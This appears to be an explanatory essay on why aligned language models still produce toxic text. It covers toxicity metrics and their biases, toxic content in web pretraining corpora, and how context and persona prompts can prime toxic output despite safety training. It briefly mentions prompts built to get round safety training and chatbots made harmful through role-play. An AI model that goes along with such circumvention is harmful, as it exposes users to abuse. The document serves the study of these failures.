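# Why toxicity persists in aligned language models

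## What toxicity and its persistence mean

In research on language models, toxicity means rude, abusive or hateful language. A language model is a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. It learns from a very large body of writing, most of it from the web and some of it abusive. Developers then give the model safety training, which is meant to make it refuse or avoid harmful output. An aligned model is a model that has had this training, whether or not the training succeeded. Aligned models generally write toxic text less often than other models, but researchers keep finding that some toxicity persists. How much persists depends on how one defines toxicity and persistence.

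### What counts as toxic

Most experiments take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free online service that gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built it to help publishers moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) labelled a text toxic when it scored above 0.5, and much of the later work followed this practice.

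In practice, "toxic" often means "above 0.5 on Perspective". The score does not depend on who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. It also does not quite match the published definition. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's instructions let the human labellers mark a comment as toxic for either.

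Toxicity is distinct from other kinds of harmful output, such as social bias, which is the reinforcement of stereotypes and inequalities through language. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) give the example, in *Large Language Model Safety*, of models that associate the word "Muslim" with terrorism. Biased output can be civil in every sentence. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that some biases show up only as a statistical pattern over many samples, so a classifier that evaluates one sample at a time will miss them.

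Complying with a dangerous request, such as one for help with a weapon, is also distinct from toxicity, and Shi and colleagues class it under misuse. A dangerous answer can be polite, and it depends on hazardous knowledge, whereas toxicity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. A finding about how models refuse questions on weapons is therefore only indirect evidence about abuse.

### Training, and the inside of a model

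In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next more probable. If that token was part of a slur, the slur becomes more probable in that context. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had no safety training.

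Safety training usually begins with supervised examples, where the model learns to reproduce suitable replies, including refusals, written by people or other models. The next stage trains the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards replies that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. For instance, *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) paired each toxic reply in a set of conversations with a harmless substitute. DPO also keeps the model close to its starting point, which is relevant to what safety training leaves in place.

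A model consists of layers, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point *h* in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector *v* in that space along which some concept varies, for example from civil to abusive. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. The most common kind computes a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, and classifies the text as toxic if the result is positive, so the weights *w* also form a direction. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses this information to generate text. Steering tests whether it does. Researchers replace *h* with *h + αv* while the model runs, where *α* sets the strength and sign of the change, and check whether the output changes.

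PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) combines a probe with steering. Welbl and colleagues trained a linear probe for toxicity on the activations of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and it reached an F1 score of 0.78. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged; 1 is perfect.) As the model wrote, PPLM repeatedly shifted its activations towards lower predicted toxicity while keeping its predictions close to the original ones. This reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 44% to 25%. PPLM works on the same principle as adding one fixed direction to the activations, but it is more elaborate because it computes new shifts as the model writes.

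### Three claims about persistence

"Toxicity persists" can mean that the model still sometimes writes toxic text. Sampling its output can test this, and results vary widely between models. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,836 responses from each of nine models to prompts about 34 identity groups. Half the prompts asked for something negative, and some were designed to get round safety training. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote hate speech in 1,253 responses, while two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, wrote none. Another language model labelled the responses, though a human check of 100 from each of the two OpenAI models found no errors. Finding none in 1,836 responses is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 600 on prompts like these. Hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as religion or race,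 is also a narrower category than toxicity.

Persistence can also mean that someone could easily make the model write toxic text, however well it behaves now. The evidence for this is how much effort it takes to bring the behaviour back. Suppression makes toxic output rarer but leaves the mechanisms that produce it in the model. After removal, bringing the behaviour back is about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. The comparison is necessary because a model that never had the behaviour can learn it too.

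Persistence can also mean that the model still represents toxicity internally, which researchers can test with probes or by inspecting the parameters directly. Shi and colleagues summarise a comparison of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, before and after DPO, in which the vectors linked to toxicity barely changed. Recognition, telling toxic text from harmless text, depends on an internal representation of toxicity, so having one is not a fault in itself. A model that moderates comments has to be good at recognition. Whether recognition and generation, the production of toxic text, rely on the same parts of a model is an open question.

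Llama-2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, shows that a model can represent toxicity even if it rarely writes toxic text. It typically refuses abusive requests, so in ordinary use it writes little or no toxic text. Yet Cheruvu and colleagues turned safety-trained models of this kind into toxicity classifiers with no extra training. They showed the model a conversation, asked whether it would be safe to write the next turn, and counted the conversation as toxic if the model gave "no" a probability of at least 0.5. Their classifiers beat the commercial services of OpenAI and Perspective by up to 28.4%. Classifying this well requires activations that distinguish toxic conversations from others, so the model does represent toxicity. The team also cites earlier work in which later training data with about 1% toxic conversations was enough to make a chatbot toxic. That finding is about chatbots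 in general, so it is likely, but not measured, that someone could easily make Llama-2-Chat toxic.

### Measuring how often a model is toxic

Gehman and colleagues used about 100,000 sentence openings from web text as prompts, had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on harmless prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones, and toxicity probability was 48% and 88%, respectively.

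The 48% does not mean that half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic. If each sample has a chance *p* of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one toxic sample in 25 is

1 − (1 − *p*)^25

If *p* is 2%, the chance that all 25 samples are clean is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one toxic sample is about 40%. A model that is clean 98 times out of 100 therefore scores rather badly on this measure.

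A toxicity probability of 48% over 25 samples corresponds to about 2.6% per sample if every prompt is equally risky, and to a higher average if the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) drew one continuation per prompt from GPT-2 and found that 4.2% crossed the toxicity threshold. If every prompt carried that same risk, the probability over 25 samples would be 66%. The gap between 66% and 48% would be expected if prompts differ a lot in risk, though the two teams also used different prompts from the set and versions of Perspective six years apart.

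Both measures rise with the number of samples. Without a prompt, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. Some studies draw far fewer samples. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports GPT-2 results over three, and a model with a 2% chance of toxicity per sample has only a 6% chance of producing a toxic one in three tries. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the sample counts match. Worst-of-25 measures are better suited to assessing a service that sends millions of replies, where rare events are certain to happen, than to describing what a typical user sees.

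### How far to trust the scores

Perspective's scores are decent on ordinary text. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 samples themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents and 80% of the samples. Human raters are an imperfect standard too. When Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each sample, the raters' agreement was only about 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

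Both teams read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real body of text resembles. If a score of 0.9 is exactly right for that mix, the odds that the text is toxic are nine to one. In output where only 2% of samples are toxic, Bayes' rule lowers the probability for the same score to roughly 16%. So as a model becomes less toxic, a larger share of its high scores should be false alarms. Consistent with this, Welbl and colleagues found that after their strongest detoxification measures, human raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

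The false alarms are more common for text that mentions some groups than others. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "a French man" scored 3%. In the most heavily filtered of the models that Welbl and colleagues trained, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Becker and colleagues found that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. The problem disappeared with an earlier study's thresholds, so it was partly due to the choice of cut-off.

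Dialect has a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues prompted their standard model with tweets in African American English and in white-aligned English. By Perspective's scores, 72% of the African American English prompts led to at least one toxic continuation among 25, compared with 59% of the white-aligned prompts. Human raters saw almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10 respectively. They rated only 100 samples in each group, so they could have missed a small real gap, but one as large as the gap in Perspective's scores seems unlikely.

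Classifiers also miss some abuse. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that all of them under-flagged implicit hate, which uses coded messages rather than slurs. The services over-flagged replies that argued against hate. Accuracy depends on who or what wrote the text. In the tests by Becker and colleagues, Perspective's F1 for hate speech was 0.93 on text from GPT-3.5, 0.61 on text from GPT-4 and 0.48 on human writing. If safety training led a model to replace slurs with politely worded contempt, its toxicity scores would fall and the training would look successful, even though the toxicity persisted.

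Perspective was still the de facto standard in 2026, according to a review that year by Hartmann and colleagues of 241 papers that use or study it. But Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Old results were already hard to compare with new ones, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers ran the RealToxicityPrompts openings through a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic.

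Researchers have begun to score toxicity in other ways. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) keeps the two 25-sample measures but takes its scores from Detoxify, an open-source classifier. But Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's own data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Other researchers use a large language model as a judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that such judges track human toxicity ratings much better than Perspective or Detoxify, both of which rated toxicity too low on average. More detailed instructions improved the match. Even so, across the paper's tests of toxicity and sentiment, 67% of the judge designs gave ratings that differed significantly from the human ones.

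## Toxic text in web-scale training data and how a model learns it

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. Several teams have measured how much pretraining data is toxic. Their estimates range from 0.01% of documents to more than 16%, partly because the corpora differ but largely because the teams counted different things.

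### How much toxic text the corpora hold

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective on WebText, the 40 GB of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and on OpenWebText, an open-source replica. Each contains about 8 million documents, collected by following links from popular Reddit posts. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to 4.3% of documents in WebText and 2.1% in OpenWebText. WebText had the higher share even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also been linked on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later quarantined, and at least 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it banned. These are minimums because OpenAI did not publish its documents' web addresses, so the team could trace only those that also appeared in the replica.

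In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) ran three hate speech detectors on 5.8 million Common Crawl pages from late 2020. The detectors flagged 4.02%, 5.24% and 6.38% of the pages. These totals are close, but the detectors often flagged different pages. A word list mostly picked up racial slurs, a simple statistical classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy, and a neural classifier flagged many pornographic pages that described violence against ethnic groups. The word list flagged 6.38% of pages when the cut-off was at least three listed terms, but 17.78% when it was at least one and 1.16% when it was at least ten.

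Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4o label 3 million English pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. They distinguished "topical" pages, which discuss a harmful subject neutrally (such as a news report on a riot), from "toxic" pages, which promote or carry out the harm (such as a page that urges racial hatred). GPT-4o labeled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages, 2.11% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages as toxic.

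| Toxic pages by type of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The columns add up to more than their totals because a page can fall under several harms. Most of what the table counts as toxic is not rude, abusive or hateful language. For example, a page of extreme dieting advice counts even if it is polite. Hate and violence, the category closest to such language, accounts for only 0.2–0.3% of pages, although some pages in the other rows must be abusive too.

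GPT-4o was also less reliable on this category than on most others. On a test set of 491 pages labelled by experts, it found 61% of the hateful or violent pages, and 73% of its flags were correct. Hateful and violent pages made up about 9% of that test set, roughly thirty times their share in the corpora, so a larger fraction of the flags in the corpora could be false alarms. Missed pages lower the estimate and false alarms raise it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

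*Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, August 2026) reports a narrower count, of extremist and hateful text in 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open corpus of about 3 trillion tokens. Mid-sized language models screened every document, GPT-4o mini rechecked the ones they flagged, and an expert on extremism read 30 of those that remained, judging ten to be extremist and another six to be hate speech. From this, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that the sample held about 100 such documents, or one in 2,000. Because the expert read only 30 texts, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be from about 36% to 70%. But the team could not check the documents that the first models had rejected, so it treats the estimate as a lower bound. Dolma has about 5 billion documents outside its code, so one in 2,000 would mean 2.5 million, or about 250,000 if the estimate were ten times too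 high.

C4 is a good example of how much the definition matters, because four measurements of the same corpus exist:

- Welbl and colleagues report that 0.6% of its documents score at least 0.5 on Perspective.
- Mendu and colleagues found 2.11% toxic across all their harms, and 0.3% for hate and violence.
- *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of ten corpora, gives 5.75% for documents in which a classifier flagged at least one sentence.
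- The same survey gives 0.01% for documents that contain a term from a list of toxic language.

The last figure is so low because C4's creators had already deleted pages containing words from a similar list. The 5.75% has the opposite problem, since a long document has more sentences that might trigger the classifier. By the same method, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) puts OpenWebText at 16.47%, nearly three times as high. But the median OpenWebText document has 634 tokens, compared with 227 for C4. If flagged sentences were equally common in both corpora and fell at random, lengthening C4's documents to match would raise its figure to

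1 − (1 − 0.0575)^(634/227) ≈ 15%

So most of the gap between the two corpora could be due to document length.

These figures are all for English text, and all but the WebText figure come from corpora that anyone can download. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that even the developers of open models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral have not released their pretraining data. The amount of toxic text in the pretraining data of current commercial models is therefore unknown, though many of them were probably trained on text from Common Crawl.

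### Why filtered corpora still contain it

C4, FineWeb and Dolma were all filtered before anyone measured their toxicity. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts toxicity filters into lists of banned web addresses, lists of banned words, and classifiers.

Address lists mostly target pornography. RefinedWeb, a corpus whose set-up FineWeb partly copied, was filtered with a list of about 4.6 million addresses originally meant for universities. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), about 4.5 million of them were adult sites, and most of the rest were phishing or malware sites. Such a list can remove a lot of sexual material and still leave abusive comments on a news site or a general forum. This is consistent with the table above, where sexual content is much rarer in FineWeb than in Common Crawl but hate and violence are not.

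Adding hate sites to the list would probably help only a little. The 16 documents in Dolma that the expert confirmed as extremist or hateful each came from a different domain. In Nikolaev and Mattheis's full sample, most of the openly extremist domains contributed only one document. Much of the other hateful text came from comments on message boards and information sites, which also host a lot of harmless text. There were exceptions, such as KiwiFarms, a notorious discussion board that contributed five documents to the sample. An address list could easily have blocked it.

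Word lists remove pages for the words they contain, regardless of how the pages use them. C4's creators dropped every page containing any word on a public list that includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces the list to an effort to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocompletions. This filter removes a page of sex education but keeps one that calls in formal prose for the expulsion of an ethnic group. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all referring to dogs or other animals. Longer lists delete more harmless text, so the creators of the WanJuan-CC corpus left out words that would have removed too many pages. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) reports that they then added classifiers for toxicity and pornography to catch what the word list missed.

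Word filtering is also incomplete in other languages. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed the German, French and Italian parts of a filtered corpus that a Swiss project had prepared for its language model. They searched the whole index for slurs, curses and insults, and each exact term returned between 4,000 and 5,500 documents on average. A matching document is not necessarily abusive, and the top results for a German phrase meaning "shut your mouth" included a translation page and a mug for sale.

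Classifiers can take context into account, but they work best on text like their training data, which is often short comments. Dolma's toxicity filter, for instance, was trained on Jigsaw's labelled forum comments (*Dolma*, 2024). Whole web pages are longer and more varied. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on their 491 labelled pages, it detected only 51% of the toxic ones, though the test was somewhat unfair because their definition includes harms that Perspective was never meant to detect. When Arnett and colleagues tried a classifier designed for web text on historical documents, it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless uses of words like "army".

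A stricter threshold catches more toxic text but soon discards much more data. Only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more on Perspective. Welbl and colleagues found that removing everything above 0.2 discarded 15% of the documents, while thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05 discarded 43% and 78%. Few developers would give up three quarters of their data when most of the discarded text is harmless. Filtering also makes models worse at recognising toxicity and at handling text by and about minorities, which makes strict thresholds even harder to justify.

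Filters for general quality do not solve the problem either. One common method scores each page by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia predicts it, and treats predictable pages as good, so fluent hate speech also scores well. Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three equal groups by this score. Pages with at least ten sexual terms were about 25 times as common in the lowest group as in the highest. But the neural detector flagged 5.77% of the highest group as hate speech and 5.66% of the lowest.

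Quality filters can even raise the share of toxic pages, because they also remove harmless ones. Mendu and colleagues note that Common Crawl has more shopping sites than C4 or FineWeb. If a filter removes product pages but keeps hateful ones, hateful pages make up a larger fraction of what is left.

Developers can also start from cleaner sources. German Commons is a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. *The German Commons* (2025) reports that 95% of paragraphs scored 0 for toxicity on average, which suggests a fairly clean corpus. It also reports that no paragraph scored above 3 in any of five categories, on a scale said to run from 0 to 7. However, Arnett and colleagues built Celadon, the classifier used, to score each category from 0 to 3, where 3 stands for open promotion of hatred or violence. If the scale stops at 3, no paragraph could have scored higher,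 so this second result is weak evidence that the text is clean.

### From percentages to tokens

Small percentages of a modern corpus are still large amounts of text. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion, assuming that toxic pages are as long as other pages on average, the shares above would amount to:

| Measurement | Share of pages | Tokens out of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
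| Any harm, Common Crawl | 4.1% | 410 billion |
| Any harm, FineWeb | 3.9% | 390 billion |
| Any harm, C4 | 2.11% | 211 billion |
| Perspective score of 0.5 or more, C4 | 0.6% | 60 billion |
| Hate and violence, FineWeb | 0.3% | 30 billion |
| Extremist or hateful, Dolma | 0.05% | 5 billion |

If toxic pages were half as long as the average page, these token counts would be roughly halved. The counts also include every token on a toxic page, even when the only toxic text is one comment at the bottom. Even so, 30 billion tokens is about four times the size of OpenWebText, which is about as large as GPT-2's training corpus. The training data for a 10-trillion-token model could include more hateful and violent pages than the total number of distinct pages in GPT-2's corpus.

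### How next-token training passes toxicity on

For each token in the pretraining text, the model incurs a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Let *c* be the context, meaning the text so far. If *q(x|c)* is how often token *x* follows that context in the corpus, and *p(x|c)* is the model's probability for it, the average loss in that context is

*L(c)* = −Σ *q(x|c)* log *p(x|c)*

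where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*, that is, when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies for that context. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the text is desirable. If people in a hostile forum thread tend to answer an insult with another insult, the model reduces its loss by predicting the second insult.

The share of toxic text in the whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to what the model will write in a particular context. Suppose that 1% of the contexts in a corpus are hostile, and that half of them continue with a toxic sentence. In the other 99%, one in a thousand does. (These numbers are invented.) The overall share of toxic continuations is

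0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.6%

A model that predicted a 0.6% chance of toxicity in every context would match the overall rate but do badly in hostile contexts. Its average loss there for predicting whether the next sentence is toxic would be about 2.56 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a model that predicted 50%. Training therefore pushes the model to learn both rates and to use the context to tell which one applies.

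The same example shows a limit of filtering. Suppose a filter deletes half of the hostile threads at random. The overall share of toxic continuations falls from 0.6% to about 0.35%, but half of the remaining hostile contexts still continue with a toxic sentence. The model sees fewer examples but still learns that a toxic sentence follows a hostile context about half the time. To change what the model learns, the filter would have to remove nearly all the hostile threads, or remove the toxic replies and leave the rest.

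A real model only approximates these frequencies. Its capacity is limited, and hostile contexts are rare, so they contribute little to the total loss. Welbl and colleagues have data that bear on whether a small share of toxic text is enough for a model to learn how such text continues. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, and others of the same size on versions of C4 that excluded documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. They then measured each model's loss on C4 documents held back from training.

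| Model | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 billion, documents above 0.2 removed | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 1.4 billion, documents above 0.05 removed | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered C4 | 2.55 | 2.91 |

Removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2 from the training data barely changed the loss on clean text but raised the loss on toxic text by 0.54. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token in toxic documents was about 7.3% for the unfiltered model and 4.2% for the filtered one. The unfiltered model had therefore learned a good deal about how toxic text continues from the 0.6% of documents that were toxic and, to some extent, from milder documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.5.

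Strict filtering made the large model worse in general, to about the level of the unfiltered model in the last row, which is a third its size. But the smaller model still predicted toxic text much better, with a loss of 2.91 against 3.52. The filtered model's difficulty with toxic text must therefore come mainly from the lack of such text in its training data, rather than from its general decline.

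CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, shows that a model can learn different rates of toxicity for different contexts. It was trained with a marker for the source of each text, so a user can request web text or Wikipedia text. When Gehman and colleagues gave it only a marker as context, the Wikipedia marker led to clearly less toxic output than the web marker, even though the parameters were the same. Ordinary prompts can have a similar effect because they also indicate what kind of text is likely to follow.

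### What happens when researchers change the data

The loss figures show what a model can predict. To test whether toxic training data also makes a model write more toxic text, researchers have to change the data and sample from the models trained on it. Welbl and colleagues did this with the same filtered models. They gave each model only its start marker and measured its toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 samples. The probability was 0.16 for the model trained on unfiltered C4, 0.09 after removing documents scoring above 0.2 for toxicity, 0.11 after removing those above 0.1, and 0.04 after removing those above 0.05.

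Each model had the same design and number of training steps, so the data is the likely cause of the difference. The small rise from 0.09 to 0.11 may be noise, since the team appears to have trained only one model per threshold. A more serious worry is that the team used Perspective both to select the training documents and to score the output, so a model could have learned to avoid whatever Perspective rates as toxic, including harmless text. But human raters also found the output of the models trained on filtered data less toxic.

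Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText, using non-toxic documents for one version and toxic documents for another. The original GPT-2 had an unprompted toxicity probability of 0.33. Further training lowered this to 0.09 with the non-toxic documents and raised it to 0.93 with the toxic ones.

Prompts differ in risk, but every unprompted sample starts from the same context, so these figures convert directly into rates per sample. Solving 1 − (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.33 gives a *p* of about 1.6% for the original model. The rate is 0.4% after non-toxic training and 10% after toxic training, more than 25 times higher, though the two models differ only in their final training documents. A model last trained on only toxic documents can still have a rate as low as 10% because each sample is at most 20 tokens long, and a toxic document can easily contain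 20 harmless tokens in a row.

The same conversion gives about 0.7% per sample for the model trained on unfiltered C4, less than half of GPT-2's rate. C4 also has a smaller share of toxic documents than WebText, 0.6% compared with 4.3%. This is the pattern one would expect if models reproduce their data, but it is weaker evidence than the two experiments because the models also differ in size and design.

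Neither experiment reduced toxicity to zero. About 0.16% of samples from the most strictly filtered model were still flagged as toxic, even though no document in its training data scored above 0.05. Some of those samples are likely false alarms, and Perspective probably scored some toxic documents too low. Luccioni and Viviano suggest that a model might also combine several innocuous examples into something offensive. If that happens often, even a perfect filter would leave some toxicity, but these experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from the other two.

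These models are small and old, and none of them had any safety training. The version of GPT-2 in the experiment has a little over 100 million parameters, and the models trained on C4 have 1.4 billion. I would not use the numbers to predict how toxic a current model will be. They also do not show how the effect grows with the amount of toxic text, since one team compared only a few thresholds and the other only two extremes.

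The experiments establish that toxic training data causes much of the toxicity in a base model's output, at least at this scale. The same is probably true of larger base models, because they train on the same next-token objective and tend to fit their data more closely. On unfiltered C4, going from 417 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.25 on clean documents and by 0.29 on toxic ones.

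## How context brings out toxic text

After learning how toxic text continues, a base model still writes it only some of the time. How often it does so depends largely on priming, a shift in what the model is likely to write next, caused by the text already in its context. The context is everything the model receives before it picks the next token: the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's instructions, any web pages returned by a search, and the model's own reply so far. Priming does not change the model's parameters, so its effect ends when the text leaves the context.

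### Priming, instructions and new training

Priming occurs when text in a prompt makes similar output more likely, even though the user hasn't asked for it. For example, a hostile forum thread may make an insult more likely when the user asks only for a summary. A model can refuse an explicit request for abuse, but this prompt contains no such request. Many real prompts contain both hostile text and a request for abuse, which makes the effects of priming and instruction-following hard to separate.

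In experimental psychology, priming is when exposure to one event influences a person's response to a closely related event soon afterwards. Psychologists must infer the effect from behaviour such as reaction times, but researchers can measure it directly in a language model by comparing the probabilities of the next token with and without the earlier text.

Some researchers also use "priming" for an effect of training. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on single odd texts, such as one that linked joy with the colour vermilion. One model then wrote that polluted water "can also be vermilion". Three exposures to a text were enough to produce a measurable effect. This kind of priming is stored in the parameters, so it lasts after the text is gone. After training, a keyword spread further if the model had previously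 given it a low probability in the original text. This relationship was much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the same texts in the context instead. From here on, "priming" means only the effect of context.

### The mixture account

A common explanation of priming starts from the fact that web text comes from many kinds of documents and speakers. The model does not know which kind it is continuing, so its prediction is an average over all of them, weighted by how well each one fits the context:

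P(next | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next | source, context)

The sum is over the sources. By Bayes' rule, each source's weight is proportional to its prior (how common it is) times the probability that it would produce the context.

Suppose that hostile forums have a prior of 2%, and that 40% of their continuations are toxic, compared with 0.5% of continuations from all other sources. (These numbers are invented.) Without any context, the toxic rate is

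0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 1.3%

Now suppose the model receives an opening that is 50 times likelier to come from a hostile forum than from another source. The odds of a hostile forum rise from 2:98 to 100:98, which is a weight of about 51%. The toxic rate becomes

0.51 × 0.4 + 0.49 × 0.005 ≈ 20%

The model's toxic rate is about 16 times higher, although its knowledge of forums has not changed. An opening can have this effect without being toxic itself, as long as it is more typical of places where toxic text is common. Context can also lower toxicity. An opening 50 times more likely under the other sources would reduce the rate to about 0.5%.

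Assigning a persona fits this account too, because naming a speaker explicitly identifies the source to continue. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) cites reports of chatbots that behaved harmfully after users had them imitate a harmful character. A persona is usually also an instruction, so these cases do not show the effect of priming alone.

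The mixture formula does not show that a language model keeps track of sources internally, because any probability distribution over text can be written as a mixture, for example by grouping the training documents by website. Wolf and colleagues have some evidence that models might track sources. In Meta's LLaMA models, the activations for statements showing a good trait and statements showing the opposite formed separate clusters. This shows that the models can tell the statements apart, but not that they weight sources by Bayes' rule. Simple repetition could also explain part of the effect. Language models tend to repeat words from their context, so a slur in the prompt could raise the chance of another slur without any inference about who is speaking.

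### What safety training could do to the mixture

In the mixture account, safety training could make hostile sources less likely, or it could make the model less toxic even when it continues text from one. These changes have similar effects in ordinary use but very different effects in a hostile context. In the example, suppose one form of training cuts the prior of hostile forums from 2% to 0.02%, while another cuts their toxic rate from 40% to 4%. The table gives the overall toxic rate after several hostile passages, each 50 times more likely to come from a hostile forum than from another source.

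| Hostile passages in the context | No safety training | Prior cut to 0.02% | Toxic rate of forums cut to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 39% | 14% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 40% | 38% | 4.0% |

The two trained models are almost equally clean when the context contains no hostile passages. With one hostile passage, the model with the lower prior looks better, but with three it is nearly as toxic as the untrained model. Testing with short, civil prompts could not reveal these differences between the two trained models.

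Reinforcement learning should in theory produce something closer to the last column. Developers usually reward good replies while penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If *r* is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

*p*_new(reply | context) ∝ *p*_old(reply | context) × exp(*r*/λ)

If the reward for toxic replies is lower than for other replies by the same amount in every context, training divides the odds of a toxic reply by the same factor everywhere. With a factor of 100, the toxic rate in the example would fall from 1.3% to 0.013% without context, and from 20% to 0.26% after one hostile passage. The hostile passage would still multiply the rate by about 20, but the rate would reach only about 0.7% even if the context were certain to be from a hostile forum. No finite difference in reward would reduce the rate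 to zero.

Actual training falls short of this ideal because it covers a limited set of contexts, and the model has to generalise to the rest. A high average reward does not rule out failures in unusual contexts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. It reports that best-of-N, which draws several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes close to this limit. This result concerns averages, so a method could reach the limit and still do badly after a rare hostile passage. Researchers have to measure whether training protects a model in such contexts.

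### Sentence openings from the web

RealToxicityPrompts provides the best-known measurements of how prompts affect the toxicity of base models' output. Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 English web sentences from each of four ranges of toxicity score, so that highly toxic sentences were as common as harmless ones. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic and 77,000 were not. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

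| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
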